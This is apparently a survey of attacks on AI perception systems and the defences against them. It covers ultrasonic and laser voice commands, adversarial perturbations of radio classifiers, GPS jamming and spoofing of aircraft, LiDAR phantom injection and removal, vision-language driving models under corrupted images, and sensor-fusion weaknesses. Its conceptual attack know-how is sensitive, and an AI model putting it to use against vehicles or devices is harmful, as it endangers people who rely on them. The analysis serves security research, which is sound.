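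In parallel work, Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time against an Amazon Echo at 2 metres. The survey by Giechaskiel and Rasmussen mentions a later attack with a range of 7.6 metres. A longer range takes more power, but at high power the loudspeaker and the air also distort the signal, producing the squared term outside the microphone, where people can hear it.

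One defence is a microphone that blocks ultrasound before the first nonlinear part, so that the copy isn't created. This is hard to add to existing devices, but their software can look for the equation's a₂m²/2 term, which accompanies the copy and which ordinary speech doesn't produce in the same proportion. An attacker who knows about this check could try to shape the signal to cancel that term.

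Light Commands, an attack published in 2020 by Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, used a laser whose brightness followed the waveform of a voice. From up to 110 metres away, the light made the microphone's diaphragm and circuitry produce an electrical signal, as sound would. The researchers suggested adding a barrier that blocks light from the diaphragm but lets sound pass around it, and requiring a further check before a device carries out a sensitive command. They also suggested comparing the signals from several microphones, because sound reaches all of them while a narrow beam may hit only one.

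The last of these remedies depends least on the physics of the attack, since it also protects against a recording or a stranger shouting through a window. The others each address one path into the microphone. The published success rates come from devices that are now several years old, so they are poor evidence of how a current phone or speaker would respond, with or without the defences.

### Learned classifiers of radio signals

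Trained models also interpret radio transmissions directly, often to identify the modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data in a wave. The receiver selects one band, shifts it down to low frequencies and records two numbers at each moment, I and Q, which together give the wave's strength and phase. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026), the network receives 1,024 such pairs and chooses among 24 types of modulation.

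Noise makes these types harder to tell apart. The QAM types represent data as points on a square grid of I and Q values. 16QAM has 16 points, and 256QAM has 256 in about the same space. At 10 dB, neighbouring points in an ideal 16QAM signal are 2.8 standard deviations of the noise apart, but in 256QAM they are only 0.7 apart, so a single sample is weak evidence of which point the transmitter sent. The network has to find the pattern across many samples. As noise grows, that fails too, and accuracy approaches the 4% expected from guessing among 24 types.

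Ordinary jamming does the same by adding power J to the noise N, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio to S/(N + J). If the jamming arrives as strong as the signal, a ratio of 10 dB falls to about −0.4 dB. Neighbouring points of 16QAM are then less than one standard deviation of the combined noise apart, and are almost as hard to tell apart as those of 256QAM were at 10 dB.

A computed perturbation needs much less power than random noise to change a network's output. A small perturbation δ changes the score margin for the correct answer by roughly g · δ, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the margin changes fastest. A perturbation aligned with g changes the margin by |g||δ|. Random noise spread over n numbers has no particular direction, so its typical effect is |g||δ|/√n, and it needs about n times the power to change the margin equally. For 1,024 pairs, n is 2,048, which gives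 the computed perturbation an advantage of 33 dB. Real networks are not this linear, so 33 dB is an idealised figure.

Sadeghi and Larsson demonstrated the effect in 2019, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*. Their perturbations did far more damage than jamming of equal power. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) compares the perturbation with the noise already present, using approximately

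PNR = (perturbation power / signal power) × SNR

If the perturbation has 1% of the signal's power and the SNR is 10 dB, the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is 0.1. The perturbation is then 10 dB below the noise, so a check of total power would barely detect it. The same paper notes that strong, clean signals are the most vulnerable.

To calculate g, the attacker must know the signal as well as the model. Sadeghi and Larsson also presented an attack that doesn't require knowing the signal, because it uses a single perturbation that works on any signal from a given source. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) describes a way to compute such a universal perturbation. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) defends against these perturbations by letting the system refuse to classify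 suspicious inputs. This gave significantly higher accuracy than an undefended network, but the receiver gets no classification for the inputs the system refuses.

The strongest objection is that the radio channel, the path between the attacker and the receiver, weakens the perturbation and rotates its phase by some angle φ. The rotation multiplies the perturbation's effect by cos φ, so the effect vanishes at 90 degrees, and at 180 degrees the perturbation helps the classifier. At 2.4 gigahertz, misjudging the path length by 3 centimetres is enough to put the phase off by 90 degrees. Reflections and timing errors add to the problem.

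Experiments in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2022) support this. Attacks failed when their design ignored the channel, and those designed for a particular channel worked only on the receiver at the end of it. Designing an attack for several receivers at once partly overcame this limit. An outside attacker who knows the channel only roughly is therefore much weaker than the 33 dB figure suggests.

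The objection is weaker when the transmitter perturbs its own signal to stop an eavesdropper from identifying it, as in *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025). The signal and the perturbation then travel the same path, so they stay aligned. That study used only signals at 10 dB or more, and the denoising study used signals at exactly 10 dB, so they provide little evidence about weak signals, where plain noise already causes many errors.

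### Satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is a real-world example of the risk of depending on one frequency band, although most receivers use conventional signal processing rather than a trained model. Civil aircraft rely mainly on signals near 1,575 megahertz from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. A transmitter 100 kilometres away with a clear line of sight is 200 times closer, so at equal radiated power its signal arrives 40,000 times stronger.

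The Baltic states and their neighbours told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) that jamming had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, according to TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace*. In April, interference affected 27.4% of flights in the region. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that ICAO itself counted 36,253 events from January 2023 to September 2024, and that a workgroup estimated 41,000 flights were spoofed in a single month.

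These figures measure different things. ICAO's count averages 57 events a day and the Baltic count about 1,000 flights a day, but one event can affect many flights. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) quotes a researcher who tracks interference and puts the current number at around 900 flights a day. The figures show that interference is routine near conflict zones, but they can't establish a trend. Interference also occurs elsewhere, as on 9 November 2026, when suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

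Crews can usually tell when jamming has cut off their position, whereas a spoofed position spreads to other equipment, because instruments that look independent in the cockpit can share one weak input. Hunt describes aircraft clocks and weather radar going wrong, and ground-proximity systems giving pull-up warnings when the aircraft is at a safe altitude. Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, fears that crews will stop trusting these warnings.

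In March 2026, Europe's aviation safety agency EASA and the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL published a joint plan against interference with satellite navigation (GNSS). At a workshop in July, they promoted alternative sources of position and time (MD80.it, *EASA ed EUROCONTROL organizzano un workshop sul GNSS interference Action Plan europeo*, 2026).

Inertial navigation is the main one already on board. It measures acceleration and rotation and adds them up to track the aircraft's movement, so radio interference can't reach it directly. Its errors accumulate, however. A constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of about

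½bt²

after time t. With b at 0.001 metres per second squared, that is 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten. Many systems therefore correct the inertial position with satellite fixes, and a forged position that drifts away slowly enough can carry the corrected estimate with it.

Visual navigation can limit the drift by matching camera images of the ground to a stored map. It needs light, a clear view and distinctive terrain, so it helps least at night, above cloud or over open sea. Ground-based radio beacons work at night and above cloud, and Hunt quotes a pilot who sometimes has to rely on them "like it's the 1970s". Their signals reach only a few hundred kilometres, so they don't cover the open ocean.

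## How trained detectors respond to corrupted input

A forged satellite position spreads through an aircraft because the instruments that receive it have no way to check it. A trained detector has the same problem with forged or missing sensor data, and it also attaches a confidence score to the objects it reports. That score comes from training. At each candidate location the network outputs a number p between 0 and 1, and in simplified form the training loss is

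L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the labels place an object there and 0 if they don't. The loss is lowest when p equals the share of similar training patterns that were real objects. In ordinary driving data nearly every car-shaped group of points is a car, so the best score for such a group is close to 1. The score takes no account of forgery, because the training data contains none.

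Whether injected points produce this effect depends on their pattern. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), 60 points in a tuned pattern were enough to make Baidu's Apollo software report an obstacle, but none of 100 random patterns did so. The detector responds to shape, largely regardless of whether that shape is physically possible, so the sparse phantoms in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* could pass for solid cars. Real objects leave an empty shadow behind them in the scan, and *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) found shadows for 597 of 607 objects in the KITTI driving recordings, but detectors learn only from the points on the object itself.

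### Nine detectors under simulated attack

Most studies of LiDAR attacks used detectors that are now several years old. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) tested a more varied set of nine detectors on 195 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long. They simulated the attacks in software, switching them on for 32 frames (3.2 seconds) and off for the next 32.

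To inject a phantom vehicle, the researchers copied the recorded points of a real one into another scene. The phantom had 100 to 200, 300 to 500 or 500 to 1,000 points. It either stayed 15 to 20 metres from the car carrying the sensor or stood at a fixed place on the road while that car drove towards it. Wherever a phantom point blocked a laser ray, the software deleted the real points behind it.

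To simulate a removal attack, they deleted points from a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, centred on a real vehicle. The share of points they deleted came from Sato and colleagues' hardware tests, and was 100% in a 20-degree sector but only 90% in a 60-degree one.

An injection succeeds if the detector reports a box that overlaps the phantom's box by at least 0.7 (shared volume divided by combined volume). A removal succeeds if no reported box overlaps the real vehicle's box by that much. The table gives the results for the hardest injection (a phantom with 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place) and for two of the removals, with mAP under attack in brackets.

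| Detector | Frames used | mAP without attack | Injection success | 20° removal success | 60° removal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% (65.2) | 100% (62.4) | 77% (60.7) |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% (68.1) | 99% (65.1) | 74% (63.1) |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% (68.7) | 100% (66.0) | 73% (65.0) |
| LoGoNet (LiDAR and cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% (67.9) | 100% (64.9) | 68% (63.6) |
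| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% (71.8) | 100% (70.9) | 71% (68.9) |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% (68.8) | 94% (65.8) | 59% (66.1) |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% (74.5) | 100% (71.0) | 53% (71.7) |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% (74.9) | 99% (71.4) | 50% (72.3) |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% (74.1) | 99% (70.7) | 54% (71.4) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better scores on ordinary benchmarks are more robust to removal attacks but less robust to injection attacks. When they ranked the nine detectors by robustness to each kind of attack, one ranking was nearly the reverse of the other (R² = 0.87).

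The number of frames a detector uses seems to explain its response to these attacks better than its accuracy does. DSVT, which uses one frame, is nearly as accurate as MSF-8f without an attack, but it detected 37% of the phantoms and MSF-8f detected 54%. Giving CenterPoint four frames instead of one raised its mAP by only 3.4 points, yet injection success rose from 32% to 45% and 60-degree removal success fell from 77% to 59%. MSF and PTT both start from boxes that the four-frame CenterPoint proposes, so the four multi-frame detectors are not independent evidence.

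Extra frames could make phantom objects more convincing and also help a detector find vehicles that an attack has partly erased. The four-frame CenterPoint stacks its scans into one point cloud. If each scan contains 500 to 1,000 phantom points, the stack contains 2,000 to 4,000, which makes the phantom look more solid. If a removal attack leaves 10% of a vehicle's points in each scan, the stack has 40% as many vehicle points as one normal scan. Stacking helps much less when no scan has any points left on the vehicle, and the 20-degree attack hid at least 94% of targets from every detector.

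The overlap rule may also contribute to the pattern. If a reported box has the right size for a car 4.5 metres long but lies 1 metre too far forward, the overlap is only 0.64, below the benchmark's threshold of 0.7. The benchmark then counts a phantom as rejected or a real car as hidden, although the vehicle would probably brake in either case. A detector that places its boxes more precisely will therefore score worse on injection and better on removal, even if it reports the same objects. Repeating the scoring with a lower threshold would show how much this matters, but Zhang and colleagues report results only for 0.7.

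### Targets that the detector would have missed anyway

The removal score includes vehicles that a detector would have missed without an attack. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, argue that counting these vehicles inflates success rates, and they exclude them from their own rate. On the Waymo data, their rate differed from the standard one by no more than 0.02. This is only weak evidence that the inflation is small, because they also count a correct detection as a successful attack if its confidence is below 0.15. The exclusion lowers the rate and the confidence threshold raises it, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

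A rough calculation suggests that ordinary misses do not explain the ATLAS result. If a detector misses a share m of the targets without an attack, and the attack hides a share a of the rest, the reported rate is

m + (1 − m)a

In the first clean frame after an attack, the four-frame CenterPoint missed about 15% of targets, so its ordinary miss rate is probably no higher than that. If the single-frame version also misses 15% without an attack, its reported rate of 77% would mean that the attack hid 73% of the vehicles it would otherwise have found. That is far above the equivalent share for PTT, which would be 50% if PTT misses nothing without an attack and lower otherwise.

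The benchmark also leaves out frames in which the simulated laser failed to fire, and these failures are more common at some distances than others. Its success rates therefore cover only attacks that reached the sensor, and a real attacker would succeed less often. Nobody has yet confirmed the ranking of the detectors with real spoofing hardware.

### What the average misses

PTT detected half of the hardest phantom objects while its mean average precision (mAP) stayed at 74.9. When the 20-degree attack hid 99% of its targets, mAP fell by only 3.5 points.

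According to the review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the Waymo dataset has about 12 million labelled objects in 230,000 frames, which is about 52 per frame. The benchmark adds one phantom to half of the frames, so phantoms would make up only about 1% of the objects even if a detector reported all of them. A removal attack likewise targets about 1% of the real objects, but it lowers mAP more than injection because the erased sector also includes objects near the target.

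The average also hides errors about objects that the detector does find. Chandorkar and colleagues found that their attacks disturbed an object's estimated direction more than its estimated size or position. A car reported in the right place but facing the wrong way can still count as detected, even though the prediction module may then extend its path into the wrong lane.

Filtering by confidence would not reliably remove the phantoms. For most detectors and types of injection, at least a fifth of the reported phantoms scored above 0.7. PHiM was an exception, with most of its scores below 0.4 when the phantom moved with the car. Real vehicles that were still detected after a removal attack usually scored no higher than the phantoms, with fewer than a fifth above 0.7 for most sector widths. Raising the threshold would therefore discard many of these vehicles along with the phantoms.

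### Copied objects in the training data

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a common training method makes detectors more likely to report phantom objects. The method stores the points and bounding boxes of labelled objects, then pastes randomly chosen objects into other scans during training. *JDT3D* (2024) traces the method to the SECOND detector and says it is widely used because it improves training. It is particularly useful for rare objects such as bicycles.

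*Text3DAug* (2024) points out that a pasted object keeps the point pattern from its original position relative to the sensor, and that random placement makes the scan unrealistic. For example, a pasted car might stand behind a wall with all its points still visible. The label still marks this impossible object as real (y = 1 in the loss above), so training rewards the network for ignoring the physical clues that could expose a phantom.

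An injected phantom closely resembles a pasted object, particularly in this benchmark, where the phantoms are also recorded vehicles copied into other scenes, although the benchmark deletes the points behind the phantom and ordinary pasting may not. A real laser would probably reproduce the vehicle less cleanly, so the simulated phantoms may resemble the detector's training data more than real ones would.

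The evidence for this cause is indirect. Zhang and colleagues added a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking to PHiM, which processes each scan in sectors. The module predicts which parts of the scene should contain objects, averages that prediction with the current observation, and filters out poorly supported data before detection. In this test, the module carried information from sector to sector within one scan, not between scans.

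The module reduced the success of 60-degree removal from 86.8% to 82.3%, but had almost no effect on 20-degree removal. Injection success rose in five of the six tests, and by an average of 2.4 percentage points across all six. Zhang and colleagues reason that errors could not have built up within a single scan, so pasted objects are the likelier explanation.

That argument has a gap, because the module also raised mAP on clean data from 49.0 to 54.3 and so may have made PHiM better at finding anything shaped like a vehicle. The experiment used only a twentieth of the training data, and both versions of PHiM presumably had the same pasted objects. A direct test would train the same detector with and without pasted objects, then attack both versions.

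*Shelf-Supervised Cross-Modal Pre-Training for 3D Object Detection* (2024) made that kind of comparison, but measured only ordinary accuracy. With 5% of the data available for fine-tuning, CenterPoint did best when pasting was off during pre-training and on during fine-tuning. Pasting in both stages gave the worst result. It may therefore be possible to remove pasting from part of the training without losing accuracy, but the comparison does not show whether this would reduce the number of phantoms.

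### The current frame and the memory of earlier ones

Earlier scans could help a detector register that a car has suddenly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues tested how much they helped the four-frame CenterPoint during a 40-degree removal attack.

In the first attacked frame, three of the detector's four scans are still clean and show the target, but the detector misses it about 47% of the time. By the fourth attacked frame, corrupted scans have replaced all the clean ones, and the miss rate reaches about 90%. In the first frame after the attack, three of the four scans are still corrupted, but the miss rate drops to about 15%.

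Attacking the current scan therefore does more damage than attacking three older ones. MSF and PTT behaved similarly. PTT's miss rate fell from about 85% to 10% as soon as the attack ended, although 31 frames of its history were still corrupted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these detectors use their history mainly to refine what they find in the current frame.

Memory offers some protection. With a clean history, the four-frame detector still found about half of the erased targets, but it lost most of that protection within 0.4 seconds as the history filled with corrupted scans. A longer memory is not necessarily enough, since PTT keeps 32 frames of history and missed 99% of targets under the 20-degree attack. PTT stores earlier boxes instead of earlier points and can refine only what its first stage proposes, so its history helps little if that stage proposes nothing at the target's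 position.

Giving more weight to earlier frames would make a detector slower to detect new objects. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van was not visible in those frames, so a detector that waits for several frames of evidence will report her later. Detectors need to respond to the current frame to quickly detect new objects and recover after an attack.

### Weather benchmarks and attacks

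Most robustness tests for these detectors simulate weather and sensor faults. Researchers created KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C by applying 27 common corruptions to three public driving datasets. *Robo3D* (2023) uses eight types of corruption at three severity levels, and *MultiCorrupt* (2024) tests detectors that combine LiDAR and cameras. Researchers still use KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

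A good score on such a test is probably a poor guide to robustness against attacks. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites work that links robustness to synthetic corruption with better performance in real conditions, but those conditions do not include an attacker. In the ATLAS tests, the detectors that coped best with removal tended to report the most phantoms, so no single score could rank them for both. Apollo ignored random patterns of injected points but reported a vehicle when the pattern was tuned.

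A detector's performance under natural corruption may still predict its robustness to removal attacks reasonably well. Fog and failed laser beams also delete points, and a detector that can recognise a car from a few points should cope better whether the loss is natural or deliberate. Weather rarely produces a car-shaped cluster of points, so natural-corruption benchmarks hardly test whether a detector reports phantom objects. Running the nine detectors on natural corruptions would have settled the question more directly, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this.

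Even among deliberate attacks, robustness to one kind does not carry over to another. Chandorkar and colleagues computed perturbations using knowledge of the detector, which assumes the attacker knows more than a roadside laser attack requires. On nuScenes, shifting points reduced the average precision for cars by 39% in FocalFormer3D, a recent detector, and by 10% in the older PointPillars. Adding points reduced it by 8% in FocalFormer3D and 85% in PointPillars. PointPillars groups points into vertical columns, which are too coarse for small shifts to matter much, but added points can change the summary of a whole column. A black-box attack typically reduced average precision by less than 2.6% in any of the four detectors tested.

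The result shows that newer designs are not reliably more robust than older ones. It does not contradict the finding that stronger detectors report more phantom objects, because these added points were meant to disrupt the detection of real cars.

### Vision-language models that answer without seeing

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. Some versions also produce a path for the car. Such a model can give a plausible answer about a scene even when its input images do not show it, much as a speech recogniser can produce fluent text from noise.

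Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models on driving questions with 15 kinds of image corruption, and then with black images. GPT-4o scored 75.8 on planning questions with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about how nearby objects were moving, it was right 59.0% of the time with the image and 59.5% without it. People answered 93.3% of these questions correctly with clean images, and were clearly less accurate with corrupted ones.

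Guessing is easier because the questions name the camera and the object's position in the picture, which often indicate the object's likely movement, and because most traffic is going straight ahead. The largest Qwen2-VL model guessed less well, however, falling from 60.0% to 23.5% without images. Naming the corruption in the question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy for 14 of the 15 types, by up to 14 points. When told of the corruption, some models replied that they could not tell, which scores badly on a test but is useful to a driving system.

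Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five newer models with simulated glare, fog, motion blur and a partly blocked lens. On questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption lowered a model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The models' confidence on these questions barely separated right answers from wrong ones, even with clean images. It scored between 49 and 57 on a measure of this separation, where 50 is chance.

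The effect was larger on questions that required counting or locating objects. Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If nearly all of that gap is overconfidence, the model's average confidence barely changed, from about 92% with clean images to 93% under glare. Gemma4-E4B followed almost the same pattern. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which is built for driving, lost between 2.6 and 6.4 points of accuracy, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly better under every corruption.

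In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured planned paths instead of answers. Motion blur raised the collision rate of UniAD, a planner without a language model, from 0.13% to 1.18%. The rate for DriveVLM, which has a language model, rose only from 0.29% to 0.38%. Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that language-driven systems are more robust to sensor corruption.

Alternatively, some of these systems may hardly use the images. DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the previous two seconds, and OpenEMMA receives the car's speed and steering over the previous five. With clean images, OpenEMMA had the highest collision rate of the seven systems, 0.58%, and its rate stayed between 0.53% and 0.58% with corrupted ones. A planner that mostly continues the car's recent motion would look equally robust, but would fail when something unexpected appeared ahead.

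These tests also use recorded drives, in which the planned path does not change what the car encounters next. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's driving depends on its images to a different degree in such tests than in interactive simulation. Stable results on recordings are therefore weak evidence that a model will drive safely with a damaged camera.

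Liao and colleagues' system adds LiDAR and radar to the cameras, and it had fewer collisions than its camera-only version under every sensor corruption. To simulate darkness, they corrupted only the camera images, because LiDAR supplies its own light. The full system's collision rate still rose from 0.14% to 0.25%.

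## Why adding sensors does not by itself protect a model

In Liao and colleagues' tests, intact LiDAR and radar did not fully protect the planner from corrupted camera images. How much a second sensor protects a system depends on how the system combines the two. The simplest methods apply a fixed rule to each sensor's finished detections.

### Fixed rules for two or three sensors

Suppose two sensors make independent errors, each missing 5% of real objects and reporting an object at 1% of empty locations. If the system accepts an object only when both sensors report it, it misses 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of objects, and its false-alarm rate is 0.01² = 0.01%. If it accepts an object when either sensor reports it, it misses 0.05² = 0.25% of objects, and its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

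If an attacker controls one of the sensors, a removal attack makes that sensor miss its target every time. A system that requires both sensors to report an object then also misses it every time, however well the other sensor works, while a system that accepts a report from either sensor still finds it 95% of the time. In an injection attack, the system that accepts either report accepts every phantom, while the system that requires both accepts a phantom only if the intact sensor raises a false alarm in the same place, which has a 1% probability.

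A third sensor allows a majority vote. The table assumes that it has the same error rates as the other two.

| Rule | Misses, no attack | False alarms, no attack | Misses when one sensor suffers removal | Phantoms accepted when one sensor suffers injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | 5% | 100% |
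| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | 9.75% | 1.99% |

Of these rules, only the majority vote withstands both attacks. If the attacked sensor reports nothing, the other two must both detect the object, and if it reports a phantom, a false alarm from either of the others is enough for a majority.

That protection depends on the two remaining sensors detecting pedestrians reliably. People return weak radar echoes, so suppose that radar misses 30% of pedestrians while the camera and LiDAR each miss 5%. Without an attack, the vote misses 3.1% of pedestrians. If an attacker removes pedestrians from the LiDAR data, the camera and radar must both detect each one, and the miss rate rises to 33.5%.

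The sensors' errors must also be independent. Fog can hide the same pedestrian from both a camera and a LiDAR. If two sensors each missed 5% of objects, and always the same ones, accepting a detection from either would leave the miss rate at 5%, whereas independent errors would reduce it to 0.25%.

### The linear fusion model

Most recent fusion detectors have no explicit rule of this kind. They merge features inside a network, and training determines how much each channel counts. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, analysed the problem with a linear model that is simple enough to work out by hand. The quantity to predict depends on three components:

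y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

Source 1 contains z₁ and z₃, and source 2 contains z₂ and z₃. In a car, z₁ might be colour, which only the camera measures, and z₂ might be depth, which only the LiDAR measures. The shared component z₃ would be whatever in both channels indicates that an object is present. A fusion model that adds up its weighted inputs computes

f = (β₁z₁ + g₁z₃) + (β₂z₂ + g₂z₃)

On clean data this is exactly right whenever g₁ + g₂ = β₃, so infinitely many weightings fit equally well.

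Suppose the true weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ are 1, 1 and 10, and the model splits the shared weight β₃ into g₁ = 1 for source 1 and g₂ = 9 for source 2. An error of 0.5 in both components of source 1 changes the output by 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. The same error in source 2 changes it by 1 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5. With an even split of 5 and 5, the error would change the output by 3 in either source. Both models get a perfect score on clean data, so we can't tell which one is fragile by measuring accuracy there.

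As long as neither shared weight is negative, the two output errors in this example add up to 6, so reducing the model's dependence on one source increases its dependence on the other. An even split limits the worst case, but the model still cannot discard a bad reading, because it only adds its inputs and never compares them. A deep network could learn to ignore a damaged channel, but ordinary training on clean data does not encourage this.

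The model proves that a fragile weighting is possible, but not that training produces one. Kim and Ghosh note that the standard least-squares solution splits the shared weight evenly, though neural networks reach their weights differently, so this result may not apply to them. Kim and Ghosh also derive a training loss that targets errors in a single source.

### Why training tends to favour one channel

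Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, and the network may learn faster from one channel than from another. In the linear model, suppose z₃ appears in source 2 at three times its numerical scale in source 1. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so source 2's weight grows three times as fast. That weight also multiplies an input three times as large, so source 2's contribution to the output grows nine times as fast. If both weights start at zero, learning stops when the contributions add up to 10, with g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 9. The prediction is then correct, so there is no error left to make the model use source 1 more.

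Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that the same thing happens in deep networks. Their greedy learner hypothesis is that a network comes to rely on the channel it can learn from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. They tested it on networks with one branch per channel and connections that pass information between the branches. To measure how much the colour branch depends on depth, they replaced the information arriving from the depth branch with its average over the training data and calculated

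u(depth | colour) = (A − A′) / A

where A is the colour branch's accuracy with the real depth information and A′ its accuracy with the average. In a network that recognises hand gestures, this was 0.63, so the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth. The depth branch lost only 1% without colour. The network was therefore using depth almost exclusively.

Wu and colleagues then changed the training to even out the learning speeds, and the networks generalised better on all three datasets tested. This supports their explanation more strongly than the imbalance alone, because they changed the suspected cause. *PMR* (2022) describes a similar explanation from earlier work by Peng and colleagues, who proposed that the better-performing channel dominates the updates and suppresses learning from the other. *Modality Competition* (2022) shows mathematically how this competition can make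 a jointly trained network worse than the best single-channel one. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) also warns that imbalance in sensor-fusion training can leave the fused model worse than a single-sensor model.

A model may come to favour one channel even when the channels are equally informative. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used stereo and multi-view images, in which each source carries the same kind of information, and found that early training still had a lasting effect on how the network combined them. Blurring the input images early in training reduced performance, and longer training did not repair the loss. In *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026), all three baseline models suppressed either colour or depth, even though models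 trained on the suppressed channel alone performed well.

None of these experiments used a driving detector, which may have good reason to rely more on one sensor. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) lists published mAP scores for five camera-LiDAR models. One, BEVFusion-MIT, scored 33.3 with cameras alone, 57.6 with LiDAR alone and 66.4 with both. Another, DeepInteraction, scored 69.2 with LiDAR alone and 69.9 with both. LiDAR measures distance directly, so a model that locates objects in 3D should probably depend on it more. Better-balanced training could get the model to use information it neglects, but it couldn't make a camera measure distance directly.

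### Attacks on one channel in 2020 and 2023

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared fusion models with single-sensor models using versions of YOLOv4, a detector that draws boxes on the camera image. Each LiDAR scan was converted into a depth map aligned with the image. One fusion model took the colour and depth data as a single five-channel image, which is early fusion. The other processed the two separately and then merged their features. Wang and colleagues call this late fusion, although it merges features rather than finished boxes.

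On clean Waymo data, early fusion had an mAP of 36.1 and the feature-merging model 35.0, compared with 32.2 for the camera alone and 23.8 for LiDAR alone. The researchers then computed small perturbations to one channel at a time, changing pixel values or shifting LiDAR points, either throughout the input or only within the boxes around cars. Both fusion models were more robust than the single-sensor models in every test. Early fusion was clearly more robust than the feature-merging model when the perturbation covered the whole image, but the two were nearly equal against the other attacks.

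The advantage varied by design. AVOD, a fusion detector that views LiDAR data from above, was very vulnerable through both channels, and more so through LiDAR. Wang and colleagues suggest that the view from above preserves every shifted point, while the depth map smooths some of the shifts away.

Training the models on attacks against one channel usually made them less robust to attacks on the other. The linear model predicts this, since weight taken from one source has to go to the other. The early fusion model also became less robust to most of the image attacks it had trained on, which the linear model doesn't predict, and its mAP on clean data fell from 36.1 to 20.0.

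Cheng and colleagues attacked newer models through the camera, which is usually the less important input for 3D detection. They computed printable patches and projected them into images from nuScenes, leaving the LiDAR data unchanged. The experiment tests whether intact LiDAR data can correct for a corrupted image, although a patch isn't sensor interference in the strict sense because it alters the scene.

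One patch lay on the road 7 metres ahead of a stationary car and was meant to hide any object nearby. The other covered about a ninth of the rear of one vehicle and was meant to hide only that vehicle. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) for the road patch and the detector's confidence in the target vehicle for the vehicle patch. The detectors discard boxes with a confidence below 0.3.

| Model | mAP, no patch | mAP, road patch | Confidence in target, no patch | Confidence in target, patch on it |
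|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 82.4 | 35.3 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 88.6 | 55.3 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 51.9 | 51.4 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The patch on the vehicle worked against every model. Average confidence fell by 79% for the six fusion models, compared with 90% for the camera-only model. The LiDAR data therefore helped a little, but not enough to keep confidence in the target above the threshold.

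Cheng and colleagues explain how the error gets through with a simplified fusion layer. If a and b are the camera and LiDAR features, and W_a and W_b their weights, the fused features are

c = W_a a + W_b b

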